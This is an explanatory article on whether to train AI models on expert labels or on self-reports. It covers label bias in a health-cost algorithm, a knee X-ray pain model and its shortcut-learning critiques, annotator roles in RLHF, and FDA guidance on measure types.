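# Choosing between expert labels and self-reports as the training target for AI models

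## What a training target is and who can supply it

A training target, or label, is the value that a machine learning model learns to predict. For a model that reads knee X-rays, the target might be the grade a radiologist gave each image or the pain each patient reported. Both are reasonable choices, but they do not always agree, and the model learns whichever one its developers use as the label. The same choice comes up in medicine, online speech moderation and chatbot training, wherever experts and the people affected by a decision judge the same thing differently.

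Most models of this kind come from supervised learning. Developers collect examples, each pairing an input (an X-ray, a year of insurance claims, a tweet) with a label. The model predicts a label for each input. A loss function measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the predictions come close to the labels. Developers then test the model on examples they held back from training.

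This procedure fits the model to the recorded labels, Y′, and never uses the true quantity the developers care about, Y. Under the common squared-error loss, the best possible model outputs E[Y′ | X], the average label among cases with the same input X. More data and a better network both bring the model closer to that average. If the label errors are random and cancel out, the average is still right, so these improvements make the model's predictions more accurate. If the labels are consistently too high or too low, the same improvements bring the model closer to a wrong value. The final test will not reveal the problem, because the held-back examples have labels from the same source.

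Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, measured what happens when developers respond to unfairness by collecting more data with a biased label. They used US census records labeled by whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, as about a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. To simulate a different quantity of interest, such as the income a person's skills deserve, they switched the labels of randomly chosen women until the two rates matched. They then trained a model on the original income labels, adding up to 200 cases through a method that picks new cases partly to make the model fairer. As they added cases, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank when measured against the income labels but grew when measured against the adjusted labels, with the model less accurate for women.

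The adjusted labels were invented, so the size of that effect means little. But a second experiment, with real annotations of 1,471 Twitter posts, showed an effect in the same direction. For each post, the researchers kept only the label from the annotator most biased against African American English, a deliberate worst case. With more data, the accuracy gap between dialects appeared to close, but the gap measured on the reference labels widened.

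### Construct, proxy, reliability and validity

Researchers call the thing they want to measure the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. Nobody can observe it directly, so a researcher might use income as a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for the construct. Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation, and the income figure may be wrong. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month, so a person who received £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

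Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater applies it. If someone measures a person's height ten times with a ruler, the readings will differ slightly because the angle of the ruler shifts and the marks are coarse. The less the readings scatter, the more reliable the measure. If the ruler is accurate, the errors fall on both sides of the true height, and the average of many readings approaches it.

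Validity is how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) gives the example of IQ scores, which are valid to the degree that differences between them correspond to differences in intelligence. A test could give a person the same score every time and still mostly reflect practice at taking tests.

Height also shows how a source can be reliable without being valid. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. A man who enters the same inflated height in every profile is a very reliable source, but his error is systematic. Systematic error goes in the same direction for a given person, group or rater, so more data does not average it out. Developers can often deal with an unreliable measure by asking again or asking more people, without changing their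 idea of the construct. If the measure is invalid, they need to replace it or rethink what it was supposed to capture.

In a loose sense every label is a proxy, because no measurement is identical to the thing measured. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that a better label does not fix every mismatch. A hospital may correctly record how ill each patient became, while the decision depends on how ill the patient would have been under other conditions.

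### Who can supply a label

Experts usually supply the training target. A radiologist who has seen thousands of knee images can judge a new one against them. But experts can still make systematic errors. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians' biases compromised the diagnosis and treatment of pain.

The affected person, who lives with the condition or bears the consequences of the decision, can supply a self-report. Nobody else has the same access to that person's pain or to whether a remark hurt them. Their report can still be inaccurate, as the dating profiles show.

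Third-party labels come from other observers, such as a relative, a teacher, or a paid online worker who has never met the person concerned. Workers who do not know African American English may mark a post written in it as offensive when speakers of the dialect would not. Research that Li and colleagues cite found that posts in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labeled offensive. The observer may also be a machine. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies reliability and validity to language models used as judges.

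People and institutions produce records and later outcomes, so using them as training targets does not avoid human judgment. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) compared two labels for diabetes in a US health survey. One came from a blood test that everyone in the survey took, the other from whether a doctor had already diagnosed the disease. Risk scores trained on past diagnoses underestimated the risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Black patients tend to see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes, which gives doctors fewer chances to diagnose them. The blood test comes closer to the third criterion researchers need, an outcome independent of both the expert and the patient that they can check each against. But instruments can also be less accurate for some groups.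 Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

Under Li and colleagues' definition, which covers all these cases, a label is biased when the probability that it matches the construct, P(Y′ = Y), differs between groups. The same column of incomes is a fair label for income but a biased one for skill, so nobody can detect the bias from the data alone.

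In practice, the choice of target depends a good deal on which data exist. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they had built their targets. The data scientists mostly made do with what was available, weighing a target's validity against its simplicity, its cost, how well a model could predict it, and whether it would carry over to other settings. They sometimes swapped a target that proved hard to predict for another, which is understandable, though a target that is easy to predict can still be the wrong one.

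### How a cost label changed who received care

The best-known example comes from Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), who describe it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems rely on software to rank patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

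Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the inputs, scores and later health records for one such algorithm at a large academic hospital. Their sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

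The algorithm predicted cost well but illness badly. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score). But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, and measures of blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function also showed the Black patients to be sicker. Black patients received less care for the same need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, they generated $1,801 less in costs per year, so an accurate prediction of cost would understate their illness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap in care, including transportation, competing demands from jobs and children, lower trust in the health system and discrimination.

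The study estimated in two ways how much difference a better target would make, and readers often confuse the two estimates. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the White and Black patients near the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%, but the higher figure did not come from a trained model. For the second estimate, the researchers trained three models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and looked at the top 3% of risk scores in the remaining third.

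| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best and the others tolerably well, so overall accuracy alone would have given a developer little reason to worry about which label to use. But the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Review by doctors did not make up the difference. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of the score. If the patients with the worst predicted health in each band had been chosen instead, 26.9% would have been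 Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found the same pattern, with 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with equal scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health and cost, keeping the rest of the system unchanged, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Comparing candidate labels can also require little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later method that identified the least biased of the three labels using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data available.

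Adding predictors did not fix the problems with the cost label. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the same data. One used 150 predictors, including past spending and demographics, and the other used 128, all about current health. At every program size, the model with fewer predictors identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. Past spending predicts future spending well, so including it moved people who spend more up the ranking. The researchers also proved that extra predictors generally do help when the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise.

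The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, based on diagnoses in medical records. If those records miss illness among people who see doctors less, as in the diabetes example, the true gap may be larger than the study found. None of the three labels came from patients' own reports. Researchers have since used such reports with knee X-rays. Pearson's *Want less bias in medical AI?* describes a model trained to predict the pain patients reported rather than the doctor's reading.

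### The same choice in language models

A chatbot's reply rarely has one correct version to copy, so developers train on people's judgments of replies. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in four steps:

1. Human annotators rank possible outputs by some standard, such as which is less harmful.
2. Where several annotators judged the same outputs, developers combine their answers, for example by majority vote.
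3. Developers use these preference data to train a reward model, a second model that can give any output a score.
4. They adjust the language model so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model on the preference data without a separate reward model.

Here the annotators' choices are the labels. If doctors and disabled people would rank two answers about life with a disability differently, the reward model will learn the ranking of whichever group the developers hired, and the language model will apply it in conversations that no annotator saw. Coyne argues that developers need to decide whether annotators are there to apply the company's own standards, provide evidence about a fact or a community's views, or exercise some authority on behalf of the public. Their role affects how to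 interpret disagreement. If annotators are applying company policy, their disagreements are mostly noise, and a majority vote can reasonably remove them. If they are supplying evidence of what a community finds offensive, a majority vote discards the spread of opinion, which is part of what the developers wanted to know.

For a pain score or a chatbot's reply, developers first have to define what they are measuring, because an expert and an affected person may be answering different questions. They can then find out why the two sources differ, assess how reliable and valid each one is, and use that evidence to decide whom to ask. They also have to work out how to ask, since a badly worded question can produce poor answers even from a good source. They can sensibly decide whether to train on the expert labels, the self-reports, or both only after these steps.

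## Training on patients' knee pain instead of radiologists' grades

Knee osteoarthritis, a gradual breakdown of the joint, affects about 10% of men and 13% of women over 60 in the United States. Black patients report considerably more pain from it than White patients. To test whether worse knee damage explains the difference, researchers usually compare patients whose X-rays have the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a radiologist's rating of knee osteoarthritis from 0 (none visible) to 4 (severe). Black patients have somewhat worse grades, but most of the difference in pain remains among patients with the same grade.

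Many people have painful knees but nearly clean X-rays, and many others have visibly damaged knees but little pain. Radiologists grade the damage on a scale that Kellgren and Lawrence published in 1957, based on White British patients. Pain that the grade does not explain could come from outside the knee, since stress or social isolation can make the same injury hurt more, or from damage inside the knee that the grade does not record. Doctors treat the first with psychological and social support, and the second with physical therapy, drugs or surgery. Earlier studies mostly attributed this pain to causes outside the knee, but they relied on the grade to capture everything inside the knee that hurts.

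The knee model that Pearson describes comes from a 2021 study co-written by two researchers from the cost-algorithm study. It tested the second explanation by training a network on patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. Training on pain lets a network pick up anything in the image that goes along with pain, whether or not radiologists look for it, while a network trained only on grades can at best match the grades.

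### The patients and the network

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a publicly funded US study that followed 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers used data from five visits over four years. After they removed incomplete records, 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations remained, each of one knee at one visit.

Patients had filled in a questionnaire for each knee about how often it hurt and how badly it hurt during activities such as straightening the leg. The answers are used to calculate the KOOS pain score, which runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The study counted a score of 86.1 or below as severe pain, a standard cutoff that includes many people whose pain is far from disabling.

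The researchers set aside 1,295 patients, with 11,320 observations, and did not analyze them until the model was final. All the results below come from this group unless stated otherwise. Black patients made up 16% of it, so the racial comparisons rest on roughly 200 people. They had severe pain in 58% of observations, compared with 38% for the whole group, and the median Black patient was in more pain than three-quarters of the other patients. (The study compares Black patients with everyone else, but 97% of the others were White.)

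The model is a convolutional neural network, which detects small patterns in an image, such as edges, and combines them into larger ones. The researchers started from ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and adjusted its deeper layers on the X-rays. Each input image showed both knees, so the researchers flipped it where necessary to put the knee whose pain the network had to predict on the right-hand side.

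For each training example, the network's loss was

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

Here Y is the pain score the patient reported and Ŷ is the network's prediction of it. The Cⱼ are 19 features that radiologists recorded for the image, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, bone spurs and narrowing of the space between the bones. The weight λ sets how much errors on those features count relative to errors on pain. The researchers chose λ and the other training settings to get the most accurate pain predictions on a separate set of patients.

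So the radiologists' judgments were also used in training, to steer the network toward medically meaningful patterns, while pain remained the main target. Once trained, the network takes only the X-ray as input. The researchers averaged the predictions of their five best networks to get a single score for each knee, which is the amount of pain expected from its appearance on the X-ray.

### How much of the pain gap the score explains

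The study measured the racial gap in pain with a linear regression:

pain = a + b × Black + c × severity + error

The variable "Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and "severity" is either the radiologist's grade or the network's score. The coefficient b is the gap in pain between Black patients and other patients with the same severity by that measure. Without a severity measure in the equation, b is the difference in average pain between the two groups, which was 10.6 points. For comparison, the standard deviation of the pain scores, a measure of spread, was 16.2 points.

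To compare the two measures fairly, the researchers converted each grade into the level of pain that patients with that grade typically reported, so that both measures predicted pain on the same scale. The researchers also ran the analysis for patients with incomes below $50,000 and for patients without a college degree.

| Gap in pain between | No severity measure | Same radiologist's grade | Same network score | Share explained by grade | Share explained by score |
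|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower- and higher-income patients | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Patients without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The grade accounts for 0.9 points of the 10.6-point racial gap, or about 9%, while the network's score accounts for 4.5 points, or about 43%. These shares are uncertain because there were only about 200 Black patients, but their 95% confidence intervals are far apart: 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the score.

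In a regression like this one, the raw gap always equals b plus c times the difference in average severity between the two groups. A severity measure therefore explains some of the gap if it predicts pain and Black patients score worse on it. The grade explains little because Black patients' grades, converted into points of pain, were only slightly worse. The network's scores explain more because they were much worse for Black patients' knees. The equation cannot show why the network scored those knees worse, and the shortcut objection discussed below depends on the reason.

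The remaining 6.1 points, more than half of the gap, may come from outside the knee, from tissue that X-rays do not show, or from differences in how people answer the questionnaire.

The network's score was a much weaker guide to individual patients' pain. Its R², the share of the variation in pain that it accounts for, was 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the radiologists' grade. The score could still account for 43% of the racial gap because that gap is a difference between two averages, and most of the variation in pain is between people of the same race. Race by itself accounts for only about 6% of the variation, based on the study's figures.

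The researchers also checked whether the network had merely refined the existing grade. They sorted its scores into five categories matching the sizes of the five grades. The categories and grades agreed on 49% of knees, and the sorted scores (R² of 0.15) still predicted pain better than the grade. The radiologists' 19 features together explained 73% of the variation in the network's score, and controlling for them did not weaken the link between the score and pain. About a fifth of the observations included MRI scans, which show soft tissue. In those, the radiologists' MRI readings explained 2% of the racial gap and the network's score explained 52%.

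The score also predicted later pain. Among patients who started with the same level of pain, those whose scores were one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. The score predicted a worsening of the radiologist's grade as well, though the effect was small (0.07 standard deviations). This is a more independent test because the grade does not come from the patient.

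### Who would qualify for surgery

Patients with worse grades are more likely to have a knee replacement. If the grade misses some painful damage, patients with that damage may miss out on surgery. In the study's data, Black patients' odds of having had knee surgery were 0.78 times those of other patients, while their odds of taking opioids were more than twice as high.

Earlier research had treated a knee as a likely candidate for replacement if the patient reported severe pain and the grade was 3 or 4. The researchers simulated a rule that kept the pain requirement but replaced the grade with the network's score, with the cutoff set so that the same number of knees counted as severely damaged. The share of knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22% among Black patients, from 10% to 13% among lower-income patients, and from 9% to 14% among patients without a degree.

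Some increase was predictable because a score trained to predict pain will overlap more with reported pain than the grade does, so more knees will meet both conditions. That does not explain why the share doubled for Black patients and rose so much less for the other two groups. The researchers call this part of their analysis speculative, and nobody received surgery on the basis of the score. The formal US guidance requires only some visible damage on the X-ray, not a particular grade, and the data do not record how surgeons made their decisions. The simulation also cannot show whether the additional patients would have had less pain after an operation.

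### A second model and a misleading 96%

In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (2023), Hill, Byrum and colleagues at Dartmouth built their own pain model using about 53,000 single-knee images from 4,794 participants in the same cohort. They also started from ResNet-18, but they cropped each image tightly around the joint and shrank it to 224 pixels on each side, compared with 1,024 in the earlier study. Their model reached an R² of 0.14 on patients it had not been trained on. They therefore found about as much information on pain in these X-rays as the earlier study had, despite processing the images differently. Because both studies used the same cohort, their agreement does not show that the result would hold in another population.

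Hill and colleagues also trained models to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a knee's pain score was below 50. The model for that question was right for 95.5% of the 10,699 test knees, mostly because only 472 of them had scores below 50. It found 4 of those 472 and wrongly flagged 18 others. A program that always answered "no" would have been right for 95.6% of the test knees.

The model was better at ranking knees than these counts suggest. Its AUC for pain scores below 40 was 0.78, meaning that if one knee were picked at random from those below 40 and one from the rest, the model would give the first a higher output 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. But the researchers counted a "yes" only when the output reached 0.5, which it almost never did for severe pain. A lower threshold would have caught more of these knees but also raised more false alarms. On the easier question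 of whether the pain score was below 90, the model correctly classified about 60% of the knees below 90 and about 60% of the others.

One result seems to support the earlier study more directly. Of the 710 knees with a grade of 0 and a pain score of 86.1 or below, the model flagged 404. Hill and colleagues present this as evidence that the model detects something the grade misses. But they do not report how many of the other 2,958 knees with a grade of 0 it also flagged, and the 404 are hard to interpret without that number. In the opposite case, knees with the worst grade and little pain, the model identified 13 of 88.

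They also argue more broadly that the best prediction of pain from an image sets a lower bound on how much of the pain comes from the knee's structure. As better images and models raise that bound, more of the remaining pain can be attributed to other causes. The argument works only if the prediction comes from the knee's structure, which the same group soon found reasons to doubt.

### Beer, refried beans and shortcuts

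A shortcut is a pattern in the data that predicts the target without reflecting what the model is meant to measure. Medical images contain many shortcuts. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on tools for detecting shortcuts, lists documented cases, including models that use chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a model that relies on it will do worst on untreated patients.

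Knee X-rays contain information about where they were taken. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and it identified the clinic an image came from with over 95% accuracy. Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed considerably between clinics. A network trained to predict an outcome could therefore do fairly well by identifying the clinic and predicting that clinic's average.

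Hill, Koback and Schilling then tested an extreme case of this idea in a paper in *Scientific Reports*. The cohort's participants had answered questions about their diet, so the researchers trained networks to predict from a knee X-ray whether a person avoided refried beans or beer. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives the AUCs as 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Some press accounts wrongly call these figures accuracies. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. According to ZME Science, they identified the clinic with 98.2% accuracy, the patient's sex with 98.7% and race with 92.1%, though about 80% of the cohort was White.

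In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*, Schilling and Hill describe how the networks relied on other sources of information when the researchers removed one, such as the make of the X-ray machine. Hill concludes that using such models to discover new medical patterns requires much stronger proof than usual.

Epidemiologists call this kind of test a negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them* explains that the researcher picks a variable that has no causal connection to the variable of interest but is open to the same hidden influences. If the analysis still finds a relationship, something other than the supposed cause must be producing it. Eating beans should have no visible effect on the knee, so a network that predicts bean-eating from a knee X-ray must be using something other than the effects of beans.

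This does not prove that the pain model used shortcuts. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's limits, warns that a biased result for the control need not mean that the main result is biased, and that a clean control does not prove the main result sound. Hill, Koback and Schilling likewise write that their own experiment "merely establishes potential." Beer is also an imperfect control. According to Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research*, first published by Maine Public, the networks predicted diet indirectly, through race, sex, city and the model of the scanner. Sex affects the shape of the bones, so the beer prediction probably relied partly on the anatomy of the knee, not only on marks left by the scanner.

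Race is the shortcut that matters most for the 2021 study, because its main finding concerns race. In *Knee Imaging Biomarkers for Sex and Race*, Yi, Xin and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell White from non-White participants on 9,582 X-rays from the same cohort and reached an AUC of 0.98. The AUC fell to 0.79 on 150 X-rays from two other centers, still well above chance, so some of what the network had used was probably specific to the cohort and its clinics. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that networks also detected race in chest X-rays and several other kinds of image, and that body weight and tissue density did not explain the result.

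### Which checks answer the objection

The 2021 researchers knew about shortcuts and ran several checks. The checks differ a good deal in how much they can rule out.

The network might have predicted pain partly by recognizing which clinic an image came from. To test this, the researchers trained it on four of the cohort's five clinics, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each clinic in turn. The network therefore could not have learned in training that images from the test clinic go with more pain. On average, R² fell only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.13, and stayed above the grade's 0.10. The score explained 31% of the racial gap in pain, against 7% for the grade. These results show that memorizing clinics was not the main source of the network's performance. They are weaker evidence of how it would do at an ordinary hospital, because all five clinics followed the same study protocol.

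The heat maps are much weaker evidence. The researchers covered one small region of an X-ray at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed most when they covered regions in and around the joint. But the bean model produced similar-looking maps, which Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, calls spurious. Yi and colleagues' race model also focused on the ends of the bones. *Mask of Truth*, a study that hid parts of medical images from networks, adds that a model can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it. A map that highlights the joint therefore can't show whether the network is detecting damage or race.

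To account for race, the researchers added race, income and education to the regression, and the score still predicted pain. A one-point difference in the score corresponded to a difference of 0.94 points in reported pain before the adjustment and 0.83 after it. A similar adjustment for clinic, age, sex, body weight and several other characteristics reduced the figure to 0.77, which is still substantial. The score also predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients and among other patients separately. Because race cannot explain differences between people of the same race, the network must have detected something other than race.

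These results show that the score contains information about pain beyond race, but some of the 43% could still come from the network recognizing race. Suppose the network had found knee damage that accounts for just 1 point of the gap, and had also learned to recognize Black patients' X-rays and predict an extra 3.5 points of pain for each. Black patients' scores would then be 4.5 points worse on average. If each point of predicted pain corresponds to one point of reported pain, the regression would leave a gap of 6.1 points, the same as the published figure. Controlling for race would not reveal the problem, because the adjustment would be the same for everyone within a racial group and so would not change how well the score predicts pain within that group.

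More than half of the gap in pain between the groups remained, which is one reason to think that the network did not rely heavily on race. If it had used race as fully as Yi and colleagues' results suggest it could have, it would have predicted the average difference in pain between the groups almost exactly, and hardly any gap would have remained. But the published numbers are compatible with partial reliance on race.

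To test whether a diverse training set mattered, the researchers retrained the network without any Black patients. For comparison, they also trained it on five sets of the same size, made by removing randomly chosen non-Black patients instead. The networks trained on these diverse sets reduced the racial gap by an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade did, compared with 2.3 times as much for the network trained without Black patients.

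That second network could not learn a direct link between race and pain, because nearly everyone it was trained on was White. When the researchers applied it to Black patients, it still explained about 20% of the gap, 2.3 times the 9% explained by the radiologists' grade. This is the strongest evidence in the study that radiologists' grades miss something real in Black patients' knees.

The drop from 4.9 to 2.3 has two possible explanations, and the experiment cannot separate them. The researchers take it as evidence that diverse data help, presumably because some kinds of painful damage are more common among Black patients and a network needs enough examples of them to learn from. But the result would also have dropped if the original network had been using race as a shortcut, because removing Black patients would have removed the shortcut. So while the 20% is fairly secure, the rest of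 the 43% could reflect knee damage, race, or both.

Even the 20% could reflect an indirect shortcut. If White patients at one clinic were in more pain and Black patients were concentrated at that clinic, a network could learn to recognize the clinic from White patients' images and then predict too much pain for Black patients there. Body weight could act as a similar shortcut, although the score predicted pain better than the grade within every weight category. The researchers held out clinics in one experiment and Black patients in another. Training on non-Black patients at four clinics and testing on Black patients at the fifth would be a stricter test, and the data are available to researchers.

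Researchers could also use the absurd targets to test the pain result. They could train the same network to predict beer avoidance, then run the study's regression on any racial gap in beer avoidance. If the X-ray score "explained" 40% of that gap too, that would show that the method can produce such a figure with no contribution from knee damage. If it explained almost none, the pain result would look considerably stronger.

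### Evidence from another hospital system

The 2021 researchers wrote that their findings needed testing in independent populations. That worry is reasonable because the field depends heavily on a single cohort, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. In *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, Gillani, von Eisenhart‐Rothe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies of a related task, predicting how the disease will develop. All but one of the studies trained their models on that cohort, and only 27% tested a model on outside data. The median AUC was 0.75 on outside data, compared with 0.81 on data from the original source.

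*Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger collection from Emory University in Atlanta, with 503,261 knee X-rays from 83,011 patients at four hospitals. About 40% of the patients were Black. The pain scores come from ordinary care, where staff ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. Knee pain averaged 4.7 among Black patients and 3.6 among White patients, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The gap in the Osteoarthritis Initiative was about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The difference in pain appears in both datasets, but the sizes of the gaps are not directly comparable, because the questions differ and the Emory patients had come to a hospital for care instead of volunteering for a study.

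The Emory grades are less dependable than the pain scores because a model assigned them, not a radiologist. On another cohort, the model matched the human grade 76% of the time, and most of its errors were off by only one grade. Price and colleagues informally looked through several hundred Emory images but did not check the grades systematically.

In a 2025 conference abstract, *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues used these data to predict pain. They selected 17,157 patients with a pain score recorded within seven days of the X-ray and compared four approaches, some built on general-purpose medical image models. All four had a typical error of around 2.5 points on the 10-point scale. That result is hard to judge because they do not report the standard deviation of the scores in their sample, which is the error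 they would get by guessing the average for every patient. They found similar errors across racial groups but did not measure how much of the racial gap in pain their predictions explain. They also trained new models instead of applying the 2021 network to Emory's images, so they did not test whether that network works elsewhere.

A second study is more relevant to surgery. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to sort 20,030 Emory patients with knee osteoarthritis into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. One group was older and had the worst grades (2.9 on average) but only moderate pain, about 4 out of 10. Another, which the researchers call pain-dominant, had milder grades (2.5) but pain of about 8. The third was younger, with mild damage and often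 a history of injury. Black patients made up 29% of the first group and 54% of the pain-dominant group.

Pain was one of the algorithm's inputs, so it was expected to produce a group with a lot of pain. Race was not an input, so the racial difference between the groups is a real finding, as is the difference in treatment. Within a year of the X-ray, about 20% of the group with the worst grades had a knee replacement, compared with 13% of the pain-dominant group. When Alkhatatbeh and colleagues analyzed all the factors together, a grade one standard deviation worse doubled the rate of surgery. Pain one standard deviation worse raised it by about 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. White patients had surgery at 1.5 times the rate of Black patients with similar grades, pain, age and sex. The data do not include insurance, income or patients' own wishes, any of which could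 explain some of this racial gap.

These figures fit the 2021 study's concern that surgeons rely on the X-ray more than on the patient's pain. But Alkhatatbeh and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite response. They compare the pain-dominant group with patients whose nervous systems are unusually sensitive to pain, and propose that identifying such patients could lead to earlier pain management and fewer treatments aimed at the joint. They may be right about some patients, but they infer a cause outside the knee from a high pain score and a moderate grade, and the 2021 study gives good reason to doubt that inference. Settling the question would require knowing how the pain model scores these patients' X-rays.

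### Using the score with an individual patient

Even if the model used no shortcuts, its score would only estimate the average pain reported by patients with similar X-rays. A patient can report much more pain than that average without showing that the model is wrong, because the score explains only 16% of the variation in pain between patients (R² = 0.16). Knowing the score reduces the typical error in guessing a patient's pain from about 16 points to about 15.

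The additional pain can have many sources. X-rays do not show cartilage, ligaments or the menisci, the pads that cushion the joint, and the pain can also begin outside the knee. The questionnaire is also imprecise. Hill and colleagues note that for people of this age, a score has to change by at least 20 points before one can be confident that the change is real. None of this gives a doctor grounds to conclude that a patient with a good-looking X-ray is exaggerating.

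Using the model in that way would also be circular. Its developers treated patients' reports as the correct answers during training, and every claim about its accuracy depends on those reports, so the score is untrustworthy if the reports are.

High and low scores therefore deserve different treatment. A high score for a knee with a mild grade is a reason to look again, perhaps with other imaging or a referral to a surgeon. A low score means only that the network did not find the cause of the pain in this image. If a clinic treated low scores as proof that patients were not in serious pain, it could miss many who were. Used this way, Hill and colleagues' classifier would have ruled out 468 of the 472 most painful knees. The simulated surgery rule has a less severe version of this problem because it requires a high score as well as severe pain. Under that rule, 40% of Black patients' knees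 would be severely painful but ineligible for surgery, compared with 51% under the grade.

The 2021 researchers suggest showing doctors the score next to the X-ray, with a heat map, as an aid, and warn that doctors may give it too much or too little weight. Giving a low score too much weight is the more serious danger for the patients the study set out to help, because clinicians already tend to underestimate Black patients' pain. A clinic that adopts such a score would do better to record the patient's own report separately and to use the score only as an added reason for treatment.

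## Deciding what is being measured and who can observe it

A radiologist's grade and a patient's pain score can both be accurate and still disagree, because the grade measures visible damage to the knee joint and the score measures how the knee feels. Developers who start from whatever labels they have can easily miss this. It is safer to write down what is being measured first and then ask who can observe it.

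The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, recommends roughly this order to companies that run clinical trials. In its nonbinding recommendations, *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), FDA calls the construct the "concept of interest" and asks companies to describe it in some detail. For example, "pain" is too vague, but "worst pain intensity over the past 24 hours" is specific enough to measure. Asking about the past seven days instead may in effect create a new measure.

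### The FDA's four types of measure

The guidance covers measures of how patients feel or function, and divides them by where the information comes from.

| Type | Who supplies the information | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-reported | The patient, with nobody else interpreting the answer | Feelings, everyday activities and the effect of symptoms on daily life, if the patient can report reliably | Pain intensity |
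| Clinician-reported | A trained health professional | Signs that take clinical judgment to assess | Severity of psoriasis |
| Observer-reported | Someone who sees the patient in everyday life, such as a parent | Visible events and behavior, especially if the patient cannot report | A log of seizures |
| Performance | The patient, by carrying out a standardized task | Abilities such as walking or memory, if the patient can follow the instructions | Distance walked in six minutes |

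Performance measures do not depend on the patient's memory of the past week. But a walk down a clinic corridor may reveal little about how someone manages at home, and a memory test that requires fine finger movements can give a person with stiff hands too low a score.

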